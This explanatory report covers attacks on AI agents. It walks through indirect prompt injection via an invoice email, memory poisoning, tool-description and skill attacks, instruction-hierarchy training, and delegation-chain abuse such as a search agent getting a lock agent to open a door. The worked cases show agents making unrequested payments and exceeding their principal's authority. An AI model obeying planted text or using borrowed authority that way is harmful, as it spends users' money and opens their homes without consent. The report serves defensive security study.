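# Prompt injection and delegation-chain abuse: two attacks on AI agents and the signals that reveal them

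## How an agent reads, acts and borrows authority

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, run in a loop in which it chooses an action, carries it out through other software, reads the result and chooses again. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. In delegation-chain abuse, an attacker exploits the way authority passes from a person to an agent and on to further agents. In both attacks, the agent does something that nobody with the right to order it asked for, and it uses working accounts, so its actions affect real mailboxes and bank balances.

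A language model without tools can do little harm of this kind, because a person has to act on what it writes. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, an article on a standard for connecting models to tools, Granados (2026) describes how the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out, creating the ticket, sending the email and updating the customer database. This is slow, but it means that somebody has looked at each step before it happens. That check disappears once software carries out the steps instead.

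### Once round the loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides the loop into planning, acting and observing. It uses "planning" to mean only that the model produces text that would count as planning if a person had written it. The software around the model, which the report calls the harness, turns the model's output into actions and the outcomes back into input.

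Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices in a mailbox. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it chooses its next step. The context contains the standing instructions of the company that runs the agent, the user's request and a description of each available tool. As the agent works, the harness adds each tool call and its result. The model receives all of this as one long text, even though the people and systems that wrote it have very different rights to give orders.

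The model then writes a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and its arguments. *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for the Model Context Protocol, the standard that Granados discusses, gives the example of a call to a weather tool with one argument, the location New York. For the mailbox, the model might call a search tool with the argument "invoice".

Nothing has happened to the mailbox yet, because the call is only text, and the model has no other way to act. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model emits a structured call and the host, the application the model runs in, executes it. AG-UI's *Tool calls*, which documents a protocol between agents and the applications people use them through, summarises this as "the agent proposes, the application disposes".

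So a program or a person can refuse a tool call after the model proposes it and before it is executed. The Model Context Protocol lets the model choose the tool and recommends that a human always be able to deny the call. Because this is only a recommendation, and the specification doesn't prescribe how to ask the human, a deployment that executes every call without showing it to anyone may still conform.

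The server then returns a result, such as a line of text with the temperature from the weather server or the messages from a mail server. If a call fails, the protocol recommends showing the model the error so that it can correct its arguments and try again. The harness adds the result to the context and runs the model again on the enlarged text, so whatever a tool returns helps determine what the agent does next. An inbox, as Surapani and colleagues observe, is both something the agent needs permission to read and a source of text that an adversary may have written, so it can carry a prompt injection.

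### Accounts, tokens and scope

An agent's only authority comes from credentials that somebody has given it, which may be a password, an account on a service, or a token. A token is a string of characters that software sends with a request and that the server checks before acting on it. Each credential has a scope, the set of actions and resources it permits. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) uses "files:read" and "files:write" as examples. If a client with only "files:read" tries to change a file, the server should refuse and name the missing scope.

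An agent usually gets a token through the user. The agent's software opens a page in the user's browser, the user approves, and an authorization server issues a token that the software attaches to every later request. If a server then refuses a request because the token's scope is too narrow, software acting for a user should ask for a broader token. Software acting on its own behalf may do the same or give up. The new request includes the old scopes as well as the new ones so that earlier permissions aren't lost. As a result, an agent's scope tends to grow during a long job.

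Agents may keep working long after the user's first interaction, which makes refresh tokens more important (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). These credentials let software renew its access without asking the user again. By the time an agent uses a permission, the user may have given consent hours or days earlier.

Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is sending a request, from authorization, which determines whether the action is allowed. Even with a valid token, a server can verify which agent is calling without establishing whether that agent may take a particular action for a particular person. The Model Context Protocol requires a server to reject any token that the authorization server did not issue for it, so a token for the mail server does not work at the bank. But authorization is optional in the protocol, and servers that run as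 local programs take their credentials from the environment, meaning the machine's settings. Surapani and colleagues cite research by Bühler and others in which servers for the protocol frequently ran with broad access to the host machine.

### What the protocols carry

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024, and it is now widely used. In July 2026 the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads overstate use because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but Surapani and colleagues also cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

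The protocol links a host to servers that offer tools, through connectors inside the host. The host's software requests each tool's name, description and expected arguments from a server, which may leave out tools that the caller's scope does not cover. The descriptions go into the context, so whoever wrote the server also wrote part of what the model reads. The specification therefore requires clients to distrust a server's notes on how its tools behave unless they trust the server.

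Since the July 2026 revision, each request has been self-contained. It includes the tool's name and arguments, the protocol version, the name and capabilities of the calling software and, if the server requires one, a token. None of the required fields records the reason for the call, so a mail server cannot determine from the request whether it resulted from the user's question or from a sentence in somebody's email.

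The best-known standard for communication between agents is Agent2Agent, or A2A, which Google released in April 2025 and which reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Ghumare (2026) reduces it to four objects in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers. An agent card lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A task is a unit of work with an identifier, a state and a history. Messages carry text, files or structured data in both directions, and an artifact is the task's output. A task can pause when the agent doing the work needs more input or authorization, with a separate state for each case.

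A2A treats the agent that receives a task as opaque. The delegating agent sees the other agent's card, the task's identifier and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory or plan. This suits companies that want to keep their internal workings private. It also means that the delegating agent, and anyone who later reads its records, has the request and the outcome but very little about how the other agent carried out the task.

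Many handovers use no such protocol. Within a single product, a coding agent (the orchestrator) can start several other agents (sub-agents) and give each a part of the job. Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026, found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside coding, apart from some tightly limited systems in which a router passes a query to a specialist. They had not yet seen organisations use explicit protocols to connect agents across several business functions. Their sample was small and the field moves quickly, but having one agent read mail and another pay bills was probably not yet common practice then.

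### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

Borrowed authority caused problems long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates code into a form the machine can run, was in a system directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's staff also had the compiler record statistics on which language features people used. The statistics file was in SYSX, so they gave the compiler a licence to write files in that directory, its home directory.

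The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The failure involved no break-in, and Hardy finds each of the obvious fixes inadequate. The compiler cannot refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because users have good reasons to name such files. It also cannot refuse every file in SYSX, because someone with proper access may want output there. Banning the billing file by name would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy argues that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the licence.

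Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler used its own licence to write statistics and should have used the user's rights to write debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to apply. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that each identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the file where they wanted debugging output, so they could not choose the billing file unless they held a capability for it.

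Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, puts the condition formally. A privilege is a pair (o, r) of an operation and a resource, for example (write, billing file), and Priv(p) is the set of privileges that a party p holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the privilege;
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy holds it;
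3. U sends a request to D;
4. as a consequence of that request, D carries out o on r.

Taken literally, the definition is too broad. The Tymshare staff intended the compiler to write to the statistics file every time a user ran it, even though the user had no right to touch that file. Gallo's model can avoid this problem because Priv(U) may include operations that U is entitled to cause as well as those U performs directly. Writing to the statistics file is then acceptable, while writing to the billing file still meets the definition. But someone must specify what each party is entitled to cause before a program can check it, which is hard to do for a request in ordinary language.

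The fourth condition is also harder to establish for an agent than for a compiler. At Tymshare, the compiler opened the file whose name the user had typed, so the cause was plain from the command. An agent's tool call comes from a model that has read the whole context, and several people may have contributed to that context. The Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* lists the confused deputy problem among the attacks on implementations of the protocol.

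### Two agents and an invoice inbox

A small company might run two agents. An orchestrator reads the inbox where suppliers send invoices, and a finance sub-agent makes payments. The user, who looks after the accounts, deals only with the orchestrator.

| Party | May read | May do |
|---|---|---|
| User | Inbox, supplier ledger, payment history | Ask for summaries; order payments |
| Orchestrator | User's requests, inbox, replies from the finance sub-agent | Write summaries; hand tasks to the finance sub-agent |
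| Finance sub-agent | Tasks from the orchestrator, supplier ledger | Make payments from the company's bank account |
| Supplier | Nothing inside the company | Send email to the inbox |

The orchestrator holds a token that the user approved only for reading mail, and it has no credential for the bank. The finance sub-agent uses its own account, which can make payments. That account's credential is valid all day, whether or not anyone has ordered a payment.

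The user asks for a summary of the week's invoices. The harness assembles the context, and the model calls the mail search. The mail server checks the token and returns four messages, which the harness adds to the context. The model writes a summary with the supplier, amount and due date of each invoice, and the loop ends without the finance sub-agent having run.

In the afternoon the user tells the orchestrator to pay one of the four. The orchestrator sends the finance sub-agent a task with the supplier's name and the amount. The sub-agent looks up the supplier's bank details in the ledger, calls the payment tool and reports back. The bank receives a valid credential from the finance sub-agent's account but no information that identifies the user, the inbox or the invoice.

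The user was entitled to order payments all day but did so only in the afternoon. Gallo calls the subset of a person's privileges that a given request selects its origin authority context. In the morning this contained only reading the inbox, and the finance sub-agent can respect that limit only if the handover includes it. A payment that morning would have exceeded the request, even though the user could have ordered it by adding a sentence. The bank would have accepted the credential whether or not the user had ordered the payment.

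## How prompt injection takes over an agent

The orchestrator bases its morning summary on four emails that outsiders wrote. If one includes a sentence meant for the software that reads it, that sentence enters the context along with the amounts and due dates, and the model may act on it. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker cannot talk to the agent and reaches it only through material it reads. In a direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the text, usually to override the instructions of the company that runs the model.

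### What counts as an injection

An invoice consists largely of instructions, such as to pay within thirty days and quote a reference number, so telling the reader to do something cannot be enough to make it an attack. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, offer a definition that allows for this. An agent that takes action aₜ at step t has suffered an indirect injection if two conditions hold:

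1. s ∉ S: an input that led to the action came from a source s outside S, the set of sources the system has authenticated at that step;
2. Hₐ(aₜ, Tr, o) = 0: given Tr, the record of what the agent has done and observed so far, the action does not serve the user's objective o.

A recipe that tells a cooking agent to bake at 350°F meets only the first condition, while an email that tells a summarising agent to send customer data to a stranger meets both.

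The definition fails on one of Siu and colleagues' examples, in which a recipe website tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment methods to charge. They call this a security violation because only the user may choose the payment method, but they also accept that the purchase serves the user's objective. The second condition is therefore not met, and the definition does not count the case as an injection. An attacker could exploit the same gap with an invoice that names a different bank account, once the user has ordered a payment. A safer test is whether the writer was entitled to give that particular instruction. A supplier may tell this company how much it is owed, but not which account to pay, because the company takes the account from its ledger.

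Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which a user tries to get something the model should refuse to everyone, such as help with a biological weapon. In a direct injection, the user may ask for something the model could properly give to someone else. Siu and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks for a confidential pricing method that an internal auditor would be allowed to see. A model that resists every jailbreak can still follow an injected instruction, such as one to pay an invoice, because the requested action is not objectionable in itself.

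### From translation to web pages

Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates the company's private report of the flaw to 3 May 2022. The flaw became public that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples of GPT-3 following instructions contained in text it had been asked to translate. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", after a well-known attack on databases. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), he pointed out that developers were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed. Within days, people were injecting instructions into a recruitment company's Twitter bot. Willison then wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to prevent the database attack but had no reliable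 defence against prompt injection.

In these cases the attacker wrote to the model directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that don't require this. If an application retrieves documents, anyone who can write something it will retrieve can send it instructions. The paper demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat service, code-completion engines and applications the researchers built themselves. It also used "prompt injection" for getting round content restrictions, so writing from that period often counts jailbreaks as prompt injection.

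### One stream of text

Developers label each part of a context as system (the standing instructions), user (the request) or tool (what a tool returned). The software then joins the parts into one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes, with special tokens to mark the labels. The model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data and only predicts the next token, as David C (2025) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The label gives the model a clue to who wrote a passage, but no mechanism inside the model prevents a sentence with a tool label from influencing the output as a user's sentence would.

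The label can also be a weak clue. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to identify which label surrounded the text. Because the text was the same under every label, the probe could learn only how the labels changed the activations.

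The researchers applied the probe to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning passages scored 85% on average as its own reasoning. They scored 83% when the researchers removed all the labels, and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as user text. The style of the passages determined the score, and the labels made almost no difference. Text in the style of a user likewise registered mainly as user text, even when it was labelled as tool text.

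In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about sources to 70% where it measured the most. This is good evidence that such confusion contributes to injection. Ye and colleagues go further and claim that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. Their probe can't quite establish that, because a label might affect the model's behaviour in a way that a simple classifier misses.

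### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on programs that query databases using the language SQL. A vulnerable program builds a query by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types, so an attacker can type a fragment of a command and the database may run it. Programmers can prevent this by escaping the input, which means marking special characters so that the database treats them as ordinary text. A better defence is a parameterised query, which has a placeholder for the input and supplies the input separately. The database then treats the input as a value whatever it contains, so a search for a supplier called "delete all records" just looks for a supplier of that name.

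Escaping works in SQL because only a few characters have a special function. In English, any sentence can serve as an instruction, so an attacker can reword one that is blocked. A parameterised prompt would need a model that processed its instructions and its material by different rules. Accepting them as separate inputs achieves little if the model then processes them the same way. Willison hoped for parameterised prompts in 2022, but a reader told him that one GPT-3 model already accepted instructions and material separately and that text in the material could still take it over. By April 2023 he thought parameterised prompts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on existing models.

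Summarizing email poses a further obstacle because the model has to interpret the text, whereas a database can find a supplier's name without doing so. To report that a supplier wants payment by Friday, the model has to process a request for payment. Software that removed every request from the inbox would remove much of what the user wanted to know.

David C concludes that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could propose a fix for Tymshare's compiler, but David C expects no complete fix for the model and would have developers use ordinary software to limit what it can do. He cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the orchestrator would lose its power to hand tasks to the finance sub-agent as soon as it opened a supplier's email,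 because suppliers have no rights inside the company. Legitimate payments would then need a separate session that took the user's instructions without reading the inbox.

### Training a model to rank its sources

AI companies also train their models to give some sources priority over others, an approach known as the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the version used at OpenAI, which ranks system text first, then the developer of the application, then the user, and tool results last. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set that satisfies the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the top. The permitted responses then shrink step by step:

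Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection is not empty; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

If the system text forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the user's request. The rule works less well for the invoice inbox, where the user wants a summary and the attacker has planted an instruction to make a payment. One response can satisfy both, so the rule, taken literally, leaves the attacker's instruction in force.

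Ranking instructions by source settles conflicts between them, but an injected instruction need not conflict with anything the user said. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) therefore treats separating instructions from data as a related but distinct property. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes two ways for injection to succeed: a model mistakes untrusted content for an active instruction, or it lets that content override a higher-ranked instruction. According to *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's published rules for its models address the first by giving tool outputs no authority by default. The paper stresses that any such defence depends on the surrounding software keeping each text's true source label.

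Training can help a model resist these attacks. Guo and colleagues had one model write low-priority messages that conflicted with higher-ranked instructions while another, GPT-5-Mini, learned to resist them, and a short program graded each response. In tests where people adapted their attacks to the model, GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranked instructions 63.8% of the time before training and 88.2% afterwards. It also improved against attacks that Guo and colleagues had held back from training, so it had learned to do more than recognise familiar attacks, which Ye and colleagues suspect is mostly what current defences do.

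Even so, the attackers succeeded nearly 12% of the time. The training tasks were also deliberately simple, such as keeping a PIN secret or using a required format, so that a program could grade them. Deciding whether a supplier's request falls within the user's errand is harder to grade. Training makes the model less likely to obey the wrong source, but it does not add a check that could stop the model when it does. It also does not show which passage in the context caused an action. Siu and colleagues call this problem instruction attribution and regard it as unsolved.

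### A census of published attacks

In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed what researchers and security teams published about attacks on agents up to July 2026. They screened 186 papers, security advisories, incident reports and other sources, and kept the 98 that described an attack or a safeguard in enough technical detail. Two people coded the sources independently, and a resolver settled their disagreements.

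They counted an attack separately only if it differed in its mechanism or in some essential part of its path, so the same trick in an email and on a web page could count once. This gave 284 attacks in eight classes:

| Class | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Tools, MCP and the action layer | 70 |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 |
| Skills and the software supply chain | 51 |
| Poisoned memory and retrieval | 34 |
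| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 |
| Backdoors that wait for a trigger | 19 |
| Attacks between agents | 18 |
| Manipulated goals, tasks and plans | 11 |

The second row understates the extent of prompt injection because Truong-Le and colleagues put an attack there only if confusion between instructions and data was its decisive mechanism. If a model obeys a malicious tool description, the attack belongs in the first row, even though it is also an injection as defined here.

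The classes are more dependable than the totals. The two coders chose the same class for 79% of the 159 attacks that both had recorded and classified. But before the resolver settled their differences, their lists together contained 367 distinct attacks, of which only 164 appeared in both. The figure of 284 therefore depends heavily on decisions about what to count. It also reflects what people have published, which may differ greatly from what attackers do most often.

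### Where attackers plant the text

An attacker can publish a web page containing malicious instructions and wait for an agent to retrieve it. The attacker may not know who the victim will be, but Greshake and colleagues note that search-engine optimisation can increase the chance of retrieval. They also found that text invisible to a human reader could still affect the model. With email, the attacker can choose the victim and when to send the message. A user may also copy text from a hostile page and paste it into the conversation, so that it reaches the model labelled as user input without the agent retrieving anything.

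Tool descriptions reach the model before it calls any tool, and they can affect which tool it chooses and what arguments it writes. An attacker needs control over a tool server, or over what the server publishes, to plant a malicious description. The description may be harmless when the company reviews it and be changed into a malicious one later.

A skill is a package of instructions and files that someone installs so that an agent can do a particular kind of work. The agent is meant to follow these instructions, so a malicious instruction is hard to tell from ordinary documentation. A skill can also include programs that do damage without manipulating the model. A digital signature identifies who published a skill but doesn't show that the skill is safe.

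Stored memory consists of notes an agent keeps between sessions, such as a user's preferences and summaries of past conversations. An attacker usually has to reach it through another channel, such as a document that leads the agent to save a note.

The review records where each attack entered and what later triggered it. The counts below cover selected pairings of entry point and trigger, and an attack may appear in more than one pairing.

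| Channel | What the attacker needs | When the text takes effect | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page or email | A page the agent may retrieve, or an address it reads | When the agent processes it | 28, for all external content |
| Tool description | Control over what a tool server publishes | When the agent selects or calls a tool | 33 |
| Installable skill | A package that somebody installs | When its code is run or built | 22 |
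| Installable skill | A package that somebody installs | On installation, loading or update | 11 |
| Stored memory | A way to get a note saved | When the agent recalls the note | 10 |

### Why weeks can pass

Siu and colleagues describe an agent's next action as aₜ ~ f(· | p, Tr, M). The model f draws an action given the user's prompt p, the record Tr of the current task, and the memory M. The prompt and record change with each new task, but the memory carries over. An attacker who gets a note into M can therefore affect an action in any later session that recalls it.

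In one of Siu and colleagues' examples of memory poisoning, a malicious document leads an agent to store a note that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights. Later, Alice asks for a database she isn't allowed to open, and the agent recalls the note and grants access. Because the note is a false statement about authority rather than a command, a search of the memory for commands might miss it.

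The delay lasts until someone makes a request that brings the note back. Suppose an email in March leads the orchestrator to save a false note about how to handle a certain supplier's invoices. If that supplier bills once a quarter, the note has no effect until June. By then the email is no longer in the context, and the false note is among the orchestrator's own notes on suppliers. Unless the software stored the note's origin, neither the model nor an auditor can easily trace it to the sender.

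Of the 34 memory and retrieval attacks in the review, 31 took effect on retrieval or recall. Other channels allow similar delays, since a skill may go unused until someone asks for the work it covers, and a web page may go unvisited indefinitely. Siu and colleagues say current benchmarks typically clear the agent's memory between tasks. Tests that do this cannot detect an attack that begins in one session and ends in another.

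### The invoice email, stage by stage

Truong-Le and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, and the invoice inbox can illustrate each. In the first, insertion, an attacker sends the company an email that looks like an ordinary invoice but contains text intended for the agent. The sender might be a dishonest supplier or someone posing as one. The inbox accepts mail from anybody, so the attacker does not need to break into anything.

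The second stage is exposure. The email has no effect until the user asks for the week's summary and the orchestrator calls the mail search. The mail server returns the attacker's email with three others, and the harness adds all four to the context with a tool label.

The attack succeeds or fails at the third stage, interpretation. The planted text presents an immediate payment as a normal part of processing the invoice. If the model treats this text only as part of the email's content, it will mention it in the summary or leave it out, and the attack fails. In this case, the model treats it as part of the task, so it plans to summarise the invoices and have one of them paid, although the user asked only for the summary.

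At the fourth stage, activation, the orchestrator turns the plan into a tool call. The attacker gains only the powers the orchestrator already has. The orchestrator can search for more mail than the user asked about or write a misleading summary, but it cannot send email or make a payment itself. However, it can hand tasks to the finance sub-agent, and it writes a call that does so. The call is well formed and the orchestrator is allowed to use that tool, so the harness executes it. The session is now hijacked, meaning that the agent has carried out an attacker's instruction.

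The fifth stage is persistence or propagation. The attack persists if the orchestrator also saves a note about the invoice for later sessions. It propagates through the task that the orchestrator gives the finance sub-agent, which never receives the email.

The last stage is detection, containment and recovery, and the published evidence on it is thin. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack, but only 278 of these pairs had been tested directly. They rated the protection strong in 32 of those, partial in 107 and limited in 139. Of the 452 safeguards in the review, 247 aim to prevent attacks, 141 to detect them, and only 16 to repair or recover from them. In the invoice case, a user who spots the strange email and deletes it removes the source of the attack, but the saved note remains in the orchestrator's memory and the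 finance sub-agent still has its task.

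## How authority is abused along a chain of agents

The finance sub-agent now has a task to pay an invoice. The task came from the orchestrator, which often sends such tasks. It contains a supplier's name and an amount, as it would if the user had ordered the payment, but it doesn't mention the email.

### The invoice payment, step by step

Surapani and colleagues trace this kind of failure in six steps. At the invoice company they are:

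1. The user authorises the orchestrator to summarise the week's invoices, which only requires reading the inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads the attacker's email along with three genuine ones.
3. The text planted in the email asks for a payment.
4. The orchestrator turns this into a task for the finance sub-agent and leaves out the fact that the user's request covered only reading.
5. The sub-agent calls the payment tool with the credential of its own account. The credential is valid, so the bank makes the payment.
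6. The bank can confirm that the finance sub-agent's account sent the order. It cannot determine that a sentence in an email led to it, or that the user wanted only a summary.

The read-only limit is lost at the fourth step. The user's request and the scope of the orchestrator's mail token both set that limit, but the request stays in the orchestrator's context and the token works only at the mail server, so neither reaches the finance sub-agent. The sub-agent then uses an account to which the limit never applied. No credential gained scope during the attack. The orchestrator was already allowed to read mail and send tasks, and the attacker used those permissions to reach the sub-agent, which was already allowed to make payments.

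The attacker's profit depends on what the sub-agent accepts from the task. This sub-agent takes bank details from the company's ledger, so an impostor who writes in a supplier's name only gets the real supplier paid. A dishonest supplier profits, because payment for its unapproved invoice goes to its own account. If the sub-agent took bank details from the task, anyone able to email the inbox could choose where the money went.

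Hardy's compiler failed in a similar way, but Surapani and colleagues point out that a model's choices are probabilistic, so they can vary between runs. If a company tests the handover once with a hostile email and sees no payment, the next such email could still succeed.

### When the abuse needs an injection

A delegation chain runs from a principal, the person or organisation on whose authority the agents act, through one or more agents to the tool that performs the action. Delegation-chain abuse means using such a chain to cause an action beyond what the principal authorised.

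*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) gives a stricter test. An agent has escalated its privileges if it takes any action outside the smallest set that would fulfil the user's query. Actions include tool calls and messages between agents, with all their arguments. By this test, the invoice attack succeeded when the orchestrator sent the task, before any money moved.

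The test is too broad because it places a needless second search of the inbox outside T_q, even though the user allowed the agent to search. Applying the test also requires knowing what T_q contains, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge is often impossible in advance. Both difficulties shrink if the test is based on what the principal permitted, but the company still has to write that down somewhere.

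The invoice attack began with a prompt injection into the orchestrator. Whether the finance sub-agent was also injected depends on whether the company treats the orchestrator as an authenticated source. Siu and colleagues define prompt injection as requiring an instruction from a source that the system has not authenticated, and their authenticated sources include system processes as well as users. If the orchestrator counts as one, the sub-agent was not injected, even though the user did not want the payment. A filter that blocks only instructions from unauthenticated sources would then let the task through.

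Other abuses involve no injection. If an attacker wrote an agent's standing instructions, the agent can misuse its permissions without being hijacked. An attacker who holds a credential with enough scope may not need to deceive a model. The table lists the main forms.

| Form | What the attacker gains | Handover | Does it need an injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text passed on as a request | The receiving agent's trust in the sender | Agent to sub-agent | Yes, into the sending agent |
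| Scope not narrowed | Everything the shared credential permits | Agent to sub-agent | No, if the sub-agent is malicious |
| A more powerful agent asked or launched | That agent's permissions | One agent to another | No, if the agent asking is malicious |
| Instructions planted in a reply | The supervisor's tools and data | Sub-agent back to its supervisor | Yes, and the sub-agent supplies it |
| Another agent's configuration rewritten | Control over that agent's later sessions | Through shared files | Usually, into the agent that does the rewriting |
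| Stolen token replayed | Everything the token permits | Agent or tool to thief | No |
| Sub-agent left running | Use of its authority after the task should have ended | Supervisor to sub-agent | No |

One attack can combine several forms of abuse. In the invoice case, the orchestrator passed on planted text as a request, and the agent that received it had a permission the orchestrator lacked.

### Getting a more powerful agent to act

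Ji and colleagues demonstrated this handover with a door lock. They used AIOS-AutoGen, which runs several agents side by side and sends each agent's messages to all the others. In their scenario, a user installs a web browser application from a third-party repository. The application comes with a search agent, and the user already has another agent that controls the locks at home.

The search agent had no access to the locks, but its author had given it instructions, invisible to the user, to have the front door opened before every search. When the user searched for something, the search agent asked all the agents to open the door, and the lock agent called its unlocking tool. The lock agent was authorized to open the door and had received a clear request to do so, but it never established whether the user wanted the door open.

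This version needed no injection into the search agent, which behaved as its author intended. Ji and colleagues also got a benign search agent to send the same request by planting it in content the agent retrieved. They reproduced the attacks on standard AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT, in which agents message each other individually, so the attack does not depend on broadcasting. These proofs of concept show that the attack can work on different systems, but they don't provide a success rate.

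ServiceNow's Now Assist, a set of AI tools for businesses, had a related weakness. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) reports that the security company AppOmni disclosed the problem in October 2025. An attacker could use agents with few permissions to find agents with more permissions and enlist them to extract data. Kolhe, who works for the identity company Okta, describes the attack in only one sentence, which doesn't establish how easy it was.

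If no suitable agent is running, a restricted agent may be able to start one. Kaplan notes in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (2026) that a coding agent's privileges depend on how and where it starts. An agent that can run the launch command may therefore be able to start a helper less restricted than itself.

### One credential for every agent

An orchestrator can also pass its own credential to a sub-agent along with the task. This is convenient for the developer, but it gives the sub-agent every permission the credential grants. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a retrieval agent that only summarises, which should not inherit write access.

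Attenuation is the rule that each handover may narrow the scope and never widen it. If Sᵢ is the scope after i handovers, the rule requires

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Sₙ.

An agent that passes its credential along unchanged satisfies this rule, because each scope equals the one before. The rule stops authority from growing along the chain, but someone still has to narrow it to fit each task.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined how much of this work common software does by default. They assumed that an attacker fully controls what the model writes, then asked what the software around it would still prevent. Their four threats are:

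- a confused deputy, in which an agent uses authority it legitimately holds for the attacker's purpose;
- a stolen token that the attacker uses from somewhere else;
- injected text that leads an agent to acquire or use permissions its task does not require;
- a compromised sub-agent with more authority than its task requires.

They assessed three agent frameworks and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) against these threats. They ran LangGraph itself with a script in place of the model and checked whether it executed calls outside the agent's scope. They inspected the code that executes tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and analysed the July 2026 specification of MCP.

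With default settings, the three frameworks prevented none of the threats. MCP partially protected against stolen tokens, because it ties each token to one server, but did not prevent the other three. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite an independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which found that by default LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit do not check each of the model's calls, with its actual arguments, before executing it.

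The frameworks are not presented as authorization systems, so developers who use them have to add these limits themselves. The result does not show how many already do. It applies only to the versions that Dantuluri and Sundi examined, and only the LangGraph result comes from running the software.

They then measured how many actions an attacker could reach through one compromised sub-agent. In each of 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, they gave the sub-agent a small task in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, each combining a tool with a resource. With a shared credential, the sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions every time. With a token narrowed to its task, it could reach an average of 1.5.

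The figure of 8,100 follows from the set-up. The shared credential permitted everything, so a larger environment would have widened the contrast. The more useful finding is that a narrowed token's reach depends on the task. If a company doubles the number of tools it runs, a sub-agent with a shared credential can do twice as much damage, but one with a narrowed token can do no more than before.

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind. They have not released their system's code, which makes their results harder to check, and they have not yet tested it with a live model. The system blocked all four threats in their own scenarios, but narrowing a token's permissions cannot stop an attack that stays within what the task permits. For example, if the user has ordered a payment to a supplier, a token that permits one payment to that supplier would still let a hijacked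 sub-agent send the wrong amount, unless the token also fixes the amount.

Narrowing each agent's scope also does not limit what several agents can do together. Ji and colleagues recall an attack on Android phones in which one app could read Gmail credentials and another could use the internet. Together, the apps could read the credentials and send them out, which neither could do alone. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar problem with information: an assistant that combines a calendar, location data, emails and contacts may infer relationships that none of these sources disclosed. Each request can be within scope even when the combined result exceeds what the principal agreed to.

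### Using a stolen token

Many agents use bearer tokens, which a server accepts from anyone who presents them. An attacker who copies a token from an agent or a tool can use it from another machine. At the invoice company, a thief with the finance sub-agent's credential could keep making payments even when neither that agent nor the orchestrator was running. An investigator would find payments from a valid account, but no hostile email and no task from the orchestrator.

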